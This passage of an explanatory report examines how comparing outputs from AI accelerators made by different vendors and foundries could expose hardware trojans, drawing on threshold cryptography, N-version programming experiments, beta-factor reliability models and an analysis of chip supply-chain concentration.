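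*x*·*C*₁ = *x*₁·*C*₁ + *x*₂·*C*₁ + *x*₃·*C*₁

Each chip returns one piece, and the computer that requested the decryption adds the pieces and subtracts the total from *C*₂. A chip with a trojan can leak its own share, but that share is useless without the other two.

Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 0.8%, because the chips work at the same time. Signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of the number of chips. Generating a key requires more communication and took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one.

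The figure of less than 1% covers only the waiting time. With all 120 chips in use, the board did 315 decryptions a second. If each chip had held a whole key and worked alone at the same speed, the board could have done about 1,000. The owner therefore needs roughly three times as many chips to do the same work.

Myst protects secrecy better than availability. Any chip can stop its group by not responding. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this risk because an unresponsive chip is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks. A chip could also spoil a decryption by returning an incorrect piece, unless the owner adds an extra cryptographic proof that the team describes. All the chips run the same program, so the owner must trust the software developer as well as the operator who chooses the chips.

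### Why a neural network cannot simply be split the same way

Myst works because multiplication by a key distributes over addition. The matrix multiplications in a neural network have the same property. If a company splits a weight matrix *W* into *W*₁ + *W*₂ + *W*₃, three chips can each multiply one part by an input *v*, and the results add up to *W*·*v*.

Between these multiplications, a network applies functions that do not distribute over addition. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two chips hold 5 and −3 as shares of the value 2. ReLU should return 2, but if each chip applies it to its own share, they get 5 and 0, which add up to 5. To get the right answer without revealing their shares, the chips would have to run a joint cryptographic protocol for each such function. A large model has many layers with these functions, so the overhead would be far above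 Myst's 1%.

Myst also uses whole-number arithmetic, while accelerators mostly use floating-point. Myst's shares wrap around at a fixed limit, so each one looks random on its own and their sum is still exact. Floating-point numbers do not wrap around, and the chip rounds them after each operation.

Even if these problems were solved, splitting the weights would not ensure a correct answer. If one chip adds an error to its share, the total contains the same error. Anyone with the public key can detect such an error in a digital signature. There is no similar test for whether a chatbot's reply is what the model should have produced, so a defense against wrong answers still has to repeat the computation or check the arithmetic.

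Mavroudis and colleagues consider the earlier Australian designs impractical because copying a computation does not keep its data secret. This criticism is too harsh, since those designs switch banks to limit the data each processor receives. Secrecy also matters less to a company mainly worried that a trojan will change its model's answers.

### Mixing vendors inside one chip

A chip designer can use diversity earlier, when choosing licensed design blocks. *High-level synthesis for security and trust* (Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposes doing this during high-level synthesis, when a software tool turns a description of a computation into a circuit. The tool produces a circuit that performs the computation twice and compares the results, following rules about which vendor's block may perform each operation.

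Suppose a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds a third. One copy could use a multiplier from vendor A and an adder from vendor B, and the other a multiplier from C and an adder from D. A trojan in A's multiplier would corrupt only one copy, so the results would differ. The multiplier also passes its output to another vendor's block, which makes it harder for two of A's blocks to work together, for example with one detecting a trigger and signaling the other to act. *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri) summarizes the approach as duplication, diversity and isolation.

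Two copies take more space and time than one. In *TL-HLS*, Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty (2017) reduced this overhead for computations with loops by having the tool search for a good schedule and choose how many iterations of each loop to lay out side by side.

Another option is to use versions of the same block from at least three vendors and vote on the output. A more elaborate voter builds up trust in each version according to how often it agrees with the others. In simulations, this detected trojans more often than a simple vote and needed less hardware for the same level of security. But a version with a trojan that waits for a rare trigger will have a perfect record until the trojan acts, so a voter that relies on past behavior may give that version more weight just when it becomes dangerous.

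All these methods depend on the design tool. *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (Pilato, Basu and colleagues, 2018) examines how a compromised synthesis tool could insert trojans itself or work with a dishonest block designer. Because the tool that enforces the vendor rules also handles every block, it could add the same trojan to both copies.

A buyer of finished accelerators cannot choose the blocks inside them, but could apply the isolation rule to whole chips. If one vendor's chip ran the early layers of a network and another's ran the last layers, a HAMLOCK-style trojan in the first chip could detect its trigger but could not directly change the final score. The trojan could still corrupt the numbers sent to the second chip, so splitting the network would make an attack harder but would not replace the comparison.

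### Making several versions of one design

Circuits can also be diversified without buying from several suppliers. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explored software that rewrites a circuit into variants with the same function. In one experiment, a machine-learning program picked out suspicious parts of circuits with known trojans, and the researchers randomized those parts. This disabled 17 of 21 trojans and affected two of the other four.

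In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) measured how much diversity helps when three copies share a voter. They simulated a 16-bit adder built from four smaller modules, with ten versions of the module available, each containing 20 to 37 logic gates. To imitate a trojan from a supplier, they fixed a wire at 0 or 1 in the same place in every module the copies had in common. They counted a failure when all the copies agreed on a wrong answer.

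Three identical copies failed with a probability of about 0.7, which was no better than a single adder. The most diverse arrangement, in which each copy used four different modules and shared few or none with the others, failed with a probability of about 0.1. It used almost the same area and power as the three identical copies, and its delay was only slightly longer, at 68 nanoseconds instead of 65.

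Part of this improvement comes from how the team defined the attack. The simulated trojan affects modules that the copies share, so copies with nothing in common largely escape it. An attacker who controlled the foundry could alter all the versions, because they are on one chip. The simulation also used permanently stuck wires, which are much easier to find in testing than a trojan with a rare trigger. The result is strong evidence that identical copies are useless against a shared flaw, but we can infer little about a real attacker's chances from the figure of 0.1.

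The experiments also show that design tools can easily remove diversity, because they normally delete redundant gates to save space, and those gates may be what makes two versions different. In one example, a 7-gate circuit grew to 25 gates when Sheikh and colleagues blocked this optimization and to 16 when they allowed it, and the 16-gate version was more likely to fail than the 25-gate one. They suggest applying their method to systolic arrays, the grids of multiply-and-add units in chips such as Google's TPU. They generated diverse versions of one such unit, which took up noticeably more area, but did not test a whole array under attack.

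A cheaper approach is to vary only the software. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) proposes running different versions of the same program on one untrusted commercial processor. For example, a program can double a number by multiplying it by two, adding it to itself or shifting its bits. A trojan that waits for a particular sequence of instructions may activate in one version and not in another, in which case the results would differ.

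SAFER PATH runs identical software on processors that are supposed to differ. Varying the software instead costs much less because it needs no second supplier, and it resembles the way Airbus runs different programs on similar lanes. But varying the software is a weaker defense against a trojan that reacts to the data itself, such as HAMLOCK, because any correct version of the program has to calculate the signal that triggers the trojan. If the trojan can detect that signal in every version, all of them will return the attacker's label.

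### Who makes the comparator?

Every voting design has a part that the others cannot check. Beaumont and colleagues accept that their voting and switching logic must be free of trojans, and argue that a small, simple circuit is much easier to make safely than a whole processor. The comparator can be small because it only checks whether results match. Its size depends on the number and width of the results it receives, not on the complexity of the processors. SAFER PATH's trusted logic used 359 lookup tables for a single bank of three processors. Hamlet and colleagues analyzed voters and comparators with formal methods, which prove properties of a circuit mathematically.

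A simple voter can compare whole results or take the majority of each bit separately, and the two rules can give different outcomes. Suppose three copies return 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Comparing whole numbers finds no majority, so the voter can raise an alarm. Voting bit by bit returns 111, or 7, which none of the copies gave. Bitwise voting would therefore be a bad choice for accelerators from different vendors, whose results may differ slightly through rounding even when every chip is working correctly.

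A trojan in the comparator can undo the defense. It could ignore a disagreement and let a trojaned accelerator's answer through. If the comparator also forwards the answers, the trojan could replace them, even when every accelerator is clean. It could also raise constant false alarms until the operator switches the comparator off. The operator can test the comparator by sending it deliberately mismatched results, but these tests would miss a trojan with a rare trigger, just as tests of any other chip would.

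The prototypes leave the problem of trusting the voter largely unsolved. The Australian team put its trusted logic on the same FPGA as the processors, so a user would have had to trust the maker of that FPGA. Sheikh and colleagues assume that some foundries are dishonest, but they inject faults only into the adders, even though the foundry would also make the voter. Myst avoids the problem by not voting. Its controller, which passes messages between the chips, may be malicious, so the chips sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones. The computer that requested the decryption combines the chips' partial results, and it is entitled to see the message anyway.

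A comparator for accelerators could borrow from both approaches. It could be a separate device with a simple processor or FPGA, made by an independent company on an older production line, that the buyer can afford to inspect. It would send the same input to two vendors' machines over separate connections, hold both answers until it had compared them, and sign the one it approved so that no computer further along could replace it. A chatbot's reply is usually only a few kilobytes, so even a cheap processor could compare finished replies, but comparing the numbers inside the model would require a much faster device.

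The buyer could also put two comparators from different makers in series and release an answer only if both approve it. An attacker would then have to compromise both comparators to get a wrong answer released when the accelerators disagree. The second comparator would have to receive the accelerators' original answers directly, since the first could otherwise alter them. Either comparator could still block a correct answer, so this design improves safety but reduces availability.

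A somewhat more capable trusted device could check the arithmetic itself. Suppose an accelerator claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The device picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones that the accelerator cannot predict, and tests whether

*A*·(*B*·*r*) = *C*·*r*

This method, called Freivalds' algorithm, misses a wrong product at most half the time, so twenty independent tests would all miss it less than once in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the twenty tests take about 2 billion, or 1.5% as many. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the tests would have to accept small differences, which would weaken the guarantee. The device would also need enough memory and bandwidth to read the matrices, and it would have to check the network's other operations separately. It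 would be much larger than SAFER PATH's voter, but it could catch a trojan in the matrix unit without a second vendor's accelerator.

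## How much does diversity lower the chance that every copy is corrupted?

The simplest estimate is a formula that Mavroudis and colleagues use to choose the number of suppliers for Myst, their board of smart-card chips. If an attacker has probability *p* of putting a trojan in any one supplier's chips, and the system combines chips from *k* suppliers, then

Pr[secure] = 1 − *p*^*k*

With *p* = 1%, the chance that every chip has a trojan is 1% for one supplier, 0.01% for two and 0.0001% for three. The cost grows in proportion to the number of suppliers, while each added supplier cuts the risk by a factor of 100.

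The same formula applies to two accelerators and a comparator that halts when they disagree. A majority vote among three chips is less safe, because two trojaned chips can outvote the third. Hamlet and colleagues use the standard formula for such a vote, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which gives about 0.03%, or about three times the risk with two chips and a comparator.

Both formulas assume that trojans are independent across suppliers, so finding one in one supplier's chips does not make one in another's more likely. Mavroudis and colleagues specify an "independent error probability" and concede that buyers of off-the-shelf chips cannot easily estimate it. Too few trojans are known to test the assumption on chips, but researchers tested a similar assumption about software in the 1980s and found it was wrong.

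### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system votes on the results. Its advocates hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and checked its output against a carefully tested reference program.

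Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

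Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed appeared in programs from both universities, even though the universities were 3,000 miles apart.

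Diversity still helped a great deal. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that people who cite the experiment against diversity often omit this. On average, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of inputs, less than a tenth of the average rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 600 times lower than a single program's. Groups also varied widely, and some were less reliable than some single programs.

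### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

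P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared mean is the chance that two programs fail together if their failures are independent, and the variance is the increase caused by some inputs being harder than others. Suppose half of all programmers would get a particular 1% of inputs wrong and nobody would get the rest wrong. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real problem.

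Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method has its own *θ*, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*_A) × (mean of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, if method B's hard inputs were a different 1% from method A's, the programs would never fail together. It is therefore better to choose methods with different weaknesses than just to keep the teams apart.

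The same mathematics can describe trojans if *x* stands for an attacker instead of an input, and *θ*(*x*) for that attacker's chance of getting a trojan into a vendor's chips. Suppose a powerful intelligence agency has a 2% chance of targeting a buyer and, if it does, succeeds with any given vendor half the time, while nobody else succeeds. Each vendor then has a 1% chance of shipping a trojan, but the chance that two vendors both do is 0.5%, rather than the 0.01% expected if their risks were independent. Adding the second vendor only halves the risk that every copy is corrupted, even if the two companies share no suppliers.

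Littlewood and Miller's version suggests choosing vendors that are exposed to different attackers. Pairing an American accelerator with a Chinese one would be the clearest example, because the government best placed to tamper with one is probably badly placed to tamper with the other.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's work. They called the programming casual and the problem too small, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

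In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had little room to differ.

The best evidence in this dispute is a larger NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development process close to the one UCLA recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate thirtyfold, from 0.6% to 0.02%. In an earlier UCLA experiment with much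 less reliable programs, voting only cut it from 27% to 20%, although the test inputs may have been unusually hard.

One of the critics' objections was that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of programs was wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and a comparator would have detected the mismatch. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, but a company that runs a chatbot can usually tolerate a halt. The objection therefore matters more for trojans than it did for missiles, and Knight and Leveson's count probably overstates the risk of an undetected error.

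Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Given the tenfold and thirtyfold improvements, Butler, the NASA engineer who doubts the value of dissimilar hardware, goes too far in calling diversity at the level of program code "discredited". Knight and Leveson only warned against relying on it for extremely high reliability.

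Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has recently revived because language models make extra versions easy to write. Those versions may not fail independently, especially if one model writes all of them.

Even a good experiment could not establish independence at the level safety engineers want. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that this is impossible for extremely reliable software. For a more modest target, Littlewood and colleagues find that engineers need to see about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. That rate is the 0.01% that the independence formula gives for two vendors, but nobody can run the test on 46,000 pairs of chip companies.

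### Measuring diversity in circuits

Subhasish Mitra, Nirmal Saxena and Edward McCluskey of Stanford proposed a way to measure diversity in hardware in 1999. Their metric covers two circuits that do the same job and whose outputs go to a comparator. For a fault *i* in one circuit and a fault *j* in the other,

*d*_ij = 1 − (number of inputs that give the same wrong output) / (number of all inputs)

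The diversity *D* of the pair is the average of *d*_ij over all pairs of faults, weighted by how likely each pair is. Suppose a circuit has four input wires, so 16 possible inputs, and a fault corrupts the output for four of them. If an identical copy has the same fault, the comparator misses all four errors and *d* is 0.75. If a different design with a different fault gives the same wrong output on only one input, *d* is about 0.94.

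Unlike Knight and Leveson's count, the metric excludes errors that a comparator would detect. It also shows that two faulty circuits can still protect the user if they produce different errors.

The metric suits accidental faults much better than trojans because it gives every input the same weight. Suppose both circuits contain the same trojan, triggered by a single 64-bit pattern. The two circuits agree on a wrong answer for one input in about 18 billion billion, so *d* is almost exactly 1, even though the attacker can supply that input at will. Calculating *D* also requires both circuit designs and a list of likely faults, which the buyer of an accelerator does not have.

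Circuits can have hard inputs too. When Hamlet and colleagues randomized circuits to disable trojans, the changes occasionally caused errors, and an input that caused an error in one variant of a circuit was more likely to cause one in the others. This contradicted their mathematical model's assumption that weaknesses are spread evenly over the inputs. Majority voting was still effective, much as it was for Knight and Leveson's programs.

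### The beta factor

Safety engineers often summarize all these dependencies in a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other components. For trojans, *β* would be the share of compromises that reach both vendors at once, for instance through a licensed design block or a foundry that both use. The chance that both vendors' chips have a trojan is then approximately

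P(both) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Suppose *p* is 1% and *β* is 10%. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for accelerators. The shared part is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. The separate part is 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, so adding a second vendor cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, compared with a hundred under independence.

The table gives the chance that every vendor's chips have a trojan, with *p* still at 1% and a shared cause that affects all the vendors.

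| Beta factor | Two vendors | Gain over one vendor | Three vendors | Gain over one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 times | 0.0001% | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times | 0.10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times | 0.50% | 2 times |

Adding vendors can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1/*β*. At a beta factor of 10%, a third vendor reduces the risk only from 0.11% to 0.10%. The buyer would do better to spend the money on removing a shared supplier, because cutting *β* from 10% to 1% reduces the risk with two vendors about fivefold.

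Knight and Leveson's results give a rough idea of how low *β* can be when people work separately. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on about 13, which corresponds to a *β* of just under 2%. The students who wrote the programs had little in common beyond a specification and similar courses. Two chip vendors that use the same foundry or design tools would probably have a higher *β*, at least for attacks introduced through that foundry or those tools.

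### An attacker who chooses targets

The beta factor comes from the study of accidents, but unlike accidents, attackers respond to defenses. If 10% of trojans normally come through shared suppliers, an attacker who learns that a buyer compares two vendors has a good reason to target a shared supplier instead of a single vendor. Among serious attacks on that buyer, *β* could rise well above 10%, so a beta factor estimated from past incidents would be too low.

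It is more useful to ask how much diversity adds to the attacker's costs. Before the buyer adds vendor B, the attacker only needs to compromise vendor A. Afterwards, the attacker has to pay

min(cost of A + cost of B, cost of a shared supplier)

Suppose compromising each vendor takes 10 units of effort. To corrupt every copy, an attacker must compromise both vendors or a supplier they share. If the easiest shared supplier takes 30 units, adding the second vendor doubles the effort required, from 10 to 20. If that supplier takes 12, the effort rises only from 10 to 12.

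A second compromise could take less effort than the first, because the attacker can reuse the plan and perhaps parts of the circuit. It could also take much more if it needs an insider at another company or in another country. It also raises the risk of discovery, since a mistake in either trojan could make the chips' outputs differ.

Hamlet and colleagues assume an attacker who can subvert only one element of a system. They reason that two components from independent suppliers are unlikely to have the same rare flaw, and that subverting both is much harder than subverting one. In their model, a message passes through six stages, each with ten alternative nodes. They suggest that the same pattern could describe a choice of compilers or testers. It also fits a chip's supply chain quite well if each node is a supplier.

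In the model, a message travels by three routes and the receiver takes a majority vote, so the attacker needs a node that at least two routes share. If the defender picks the routes at random, such a node exists 86% of the time, and an attacker who knows the routes succeeds that often. An attacker who must choose a node without knowing the routes succeeds only 2.8% of the time. If the defender picks routes with no node in common, the attacker cannot succeed. Airbus similarly stopped relying on chance to make its design teams choose different parts. Secrecy also helps, but it is hard to hide who makes accelerators and who their largest customers are.

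In another of their models, a system has five components, and each version of a component gives a wrong result on a random 1 in 256 inputs. If every component has three different versions and a vote, an attacker who tries one input succeeds about 0.02% of the time. If one of the five has only a single version, the figure rises to 0.41%, about eighteen times as much. A buyer whose two makes of accelerator share one piece of software is in a similar position.

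An attacker who has compromised both vendors still has to make the two trojans produce the same wrong answer. A trigger in the input activates both at once, but matching their outputs is harder, and the difficulty depends on the task. Two unrelated trojans that each pick a random wrong label in a ten-class image classifier will agree one time in nine, but they would almost never produce the same wrong paragraph in a chatbot's reply. Mavroudis and colleagues make a similar point about Myst, which can keep a key secret even if every chip is compromised, as long as the attackers do not all work together.

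A single attacker who controls the trojans in two different chips can design their outputs to match instead of relying on chance. The attacker could build a HAMLOCK-style trojan for the same label into both chips, and the outputs would match if the comparator checked only the label. If the comparator also checked the scores for every label, both trojans would have to shift those scores by nearly the same amount on hardware that computes them differently. A buyer can therefore make a double compromise harder without adding a third vendor, by comparing more of what the chips calculate.

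## How independent are the supply chains of today's AI chips?

Many companies design leading accelerators, but nearly all of them rely on one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC. It makes the main computing silicon for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor. A buyer who compares chips from any two of these eight companies is well protected against a dishonest designer, but much less protected against an attacker inside TSMC. Every other supplier that two vendors share also raises the beta factor, the share of compromises that reach both at once.

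### Designers, licensed blocks and design software

Nvidia, which supplies more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, designs its own GPUs, as does AMD. Companies with less experience usually hire a partner to turn their logic into a layout that a foundry can make, and only a few firms do this work for the most advanced chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom. OpenAI also developed its first accelerator, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). An attacker inside Broadcom might therefore be able to reach both chips, even though they belong to rival companies. Amazon has used other partners, including Marvell and Alchip.

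Arm and Synopsys took roughly two thirds of the revenue from licensed design blocks in 2024. Accelerator companies rarely disclose which blocks they license, but these are typically small processor cores, memory controllers and the circuits that connect a chip to its neighbors. The companies mostly design their own matrix units, the circuits that multiply small matrices. A trojan in a licensed block would therefore probably be at the edge of the chip. It could still corrupt numbers on their way in or out. But two vendors' chips move data in different orders and formats, so making both give the same wrong answer would be hard.

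Design software is more concentrated still. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have about three quarters of the world market, and their share is higher for the most advanced chips. A compromised tool could affect almost every Western accelerator. However, designers often check the output of one company's tool with another company's tool, which might reveal circuitry that was not in the original description.

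AI models may become another tool that chip companies share. SiliconANGLE reports that Jalapeño took only nine months to design because AI did some of the manual work, and that Anthropic plans to train its model Claude to test new chip designs. If several chip companies use the same model to look for errors, they may all miss the same ones.

### Foundries

TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of advanced accelerators is higher. Even Intel, which has its own factories, had TSMC make its Gaudi 3.

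However, TSMC makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona and others in Taiwan, and different accelerators use different generations of its manufacturing process. A rogue process engineer at one site might therefore be able to tamper with only one of a buyer's two chips, but someone with access to both vendors' layout files could tamper with both.

Samsung makes a few accelerators, including the South Korean company Rebellions' Rebel-Quad, which also uses Samsung's packaging and memory. Anthropic, a much larger customer, may follow, but nobody has confirmed it. Anthropic announced on August 5, 2026, that it was building a team to design its own chips. It gave no timeline and did not say whether it would make them itself, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*.

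Anthropic's link to Samsung comes from press reports. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people with direct knowledge of the project who said that Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked to Samsung about possibly manufacturing it. Reports in October described about 200,000 chips made on Samsung's 2-nanometre process, with Broadcom handling the design. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) presents the project as settled, with production and packaging in South Korea. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* says only that Samsung "may be on the verge" of a deal. Other reports say Anthropic is talking to TSMC.

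If the October reports are right, Anthropic could compare its own chip with the TPUs it already uses. The two would come from different foundries, but Broadcom would have worked on both layouts.

### Packaging and memory

An accelerator's package holds the computing silicon and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store a model's weights while the model runs. TSMC also does most of this advanced packaging, though other companies handle some steps. AMD relies on outside facilities in China, Malaysia and Taiwan for nearly all its assembly and final testing, according to *What Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. told the SEC could break it*, a summary of the company's filings. A shared packaging company is less dangerous than a shared foundry because it receives finished silicon, so its main opportunity for attack is to swap in a malicious chiplet.

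Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). The investment firm Bernstein estimates from regional export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

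With so few suppliers, two accelerators are likely to share one. If each accelerator's memory came from a single company, picked at random in proportion to the second-quarter shares, two accelerators would have the same supplier 38% of the time. In practice, one accelerator model often has several memory suppliers, so a large buyer may not know which of its machines have the same one.

Each HBM stack also contains a logic chip, called the base die, that passes data between the memory and the processor. Every weight stored in the stack goes through it. 박 reports that Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation, in its own foundry. SK hynix has TSMC make its version. A TSMC-made accelerator with Samsung HBM4 therefore contains logic from both foundries. A buyer who chooses a Samsung-made accelerator to avoid TSMC could still get a TSMC base die if the HBM4 comes from SK hynix.

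A trojan in a base die could not easily change an answer unnoticed. The numbers passing through the die aren't labeled by model layer, and the trojan would also have to adjust the error-correcting bits that the processor checks. However, an attacker who knew the model could look for particular weights, which might appear in the same number format in both vendors' memory.

CXMT is China's largest maker of ordinary memory. Counterpoint Research estimated that it had 9% of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, in the third quarter of 2026 (cited in 凤凰网, *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). If CXMT can make enough HBM, Chinese accelerator companies could depend less on the other three suppliers.

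### The rest of the server

Two accelerators with no common supplier may still sit in servers that share an assembler or important parts. A few mostly Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble AI servers for competing customers. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. Aspeed, another Taiwanese company, supplies about 70% of these controllers. A trojan in this controller could help an attacker replace an accelerator's firmware, although the accelerator should reject firmware without the vendor's digital signature.

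The host processor is a more direct risk. It prepares the user's text for the accelerator and handles the result. If both servers have the same make of host, a trojan there could change the question before either accelerator receives it. The accelerators would then agree on a correct answer to the altered question. The number of hosts per GPU is also rising. 凤凰网 reports Counterpoint's finding that AI data centers have gone from four GPUs per host processor to about two.

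Vendors often sell parts for each other's servers. Many servers with Nvidia GPUs have AMD host processors, and Microsoft's cloud servers with AMD's MI300X use Nvidia network cards. A buyer who pairs an Nvidia server with an AMD server may therefore have parts from both companies in each. Nvidia's largest systems don't need AMD host processors because they connect 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's own Grace processors. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia also sells the switches and network cards. Buying the whole system from Nvidia gives one company control of every part, which is acceptable for this defense as long as the second server contains nothing from Nvidia.

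Each vendor has its own compiler, but the vendors share much of the surrounding software. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a framework for building models, and many run finished models with vLLM, an open-source program that supports all six accelerators in the table below. Nvidia's and AMD's compilers both build on LLVM, an open-source project. Google's TPU compiler was not open source in late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. That makes it harder for outsiders to inspect, but less exposed to an attacker who slips a change into a public project. If both servers run the same malicious software, comparing the accelerators will not reveal it, just as it would not reveal a hardware trojan present in both.

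### Which pairs share what

The table lists the main suppliers for six accelerators.

| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | HBM supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Nvidia | TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| AMD MI355X | AMD | TSMC | Samsung, Micron |
| Google TPU v7 | Google with Broadcom | TSMC | One or more of the same three |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon with outside partners | TSMC | One or more of the same three |
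| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | Rebellions | Samsung | Samsung |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Huawei | Probably SMIC | Huawei's own brand; maker unknown |

These six accelerators form fifteen pairs, which fall into four groups.

| Pair | Foundry | Memory supplier | Design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Shared | Probably shared | Shared |
| One of those four and Rebellions | Separate | Possibly shared | Probably shared |
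| One of those four and Huawei | Separate | Probably separate | Unclear |
| Rebellions and Huawei | Separate | Probably separate | Unclear |

The first group includes six of the fifteen pairs and nearly all the accelerators that a large Western company can buy in quantity.

*Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) sets a strict standard for comparing two chiplets that do the same job. It rates a pair as safe only if the two chiplets have different vendors, different foundries and different suppliers of licensed blocks. By that standard, none of the six pairs of TSMC-made accelerators is safe. A buyer cannot confirm that any other pair is safe, because the lists of licensed blocks are secret.

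The standard is a useful checklist, but it is too strict for judging whether supply chains are independent, because it counts any shared supplier as a failure even though some can do much more harm than others. An attacker inside TSMC who wanted to corrupt both an Nvidia and an AMD chip would still have to understand two unrelated layouts, find room for extra circuitry in each and make both chips produce the same wrong answers.

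### Which trojans each pairing can expose

Using two chip designs made by the same foundry, such as an Nvidia GPU and a TPU, is a strong defense against a trojan inserted by either company's designers. It also helps against an attacker at the foundry who has access to only one design. It is a weak defense against the foundry's management, or a government that can give the management orders.

Making one design at two foundries, by contrast, helps expose a trojan added by one foundry but not one in the shared design. Elon Musk said in 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make Tesla's AI5 chip, in slightly different physical versions that should run the same software identically. If TSMC added a trojan to its version, Samsung's would not have it, and the chips' outputs would differ once the trojan acted. But both versions would contain a trojan that a Tesla engineer put into the design or that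 came in a licensed block.

Both chips in such a pair follow the same logic, so they should round numbers the same way and produce results that match in every bit. The comparator could then treat any difference as an error and catch even small changes made by a trojan in one of the chips. Few buyers can use this method, because a company has to pay for two physical designs, and none of the six accelerators in the table has a second foundry for its main silicon.

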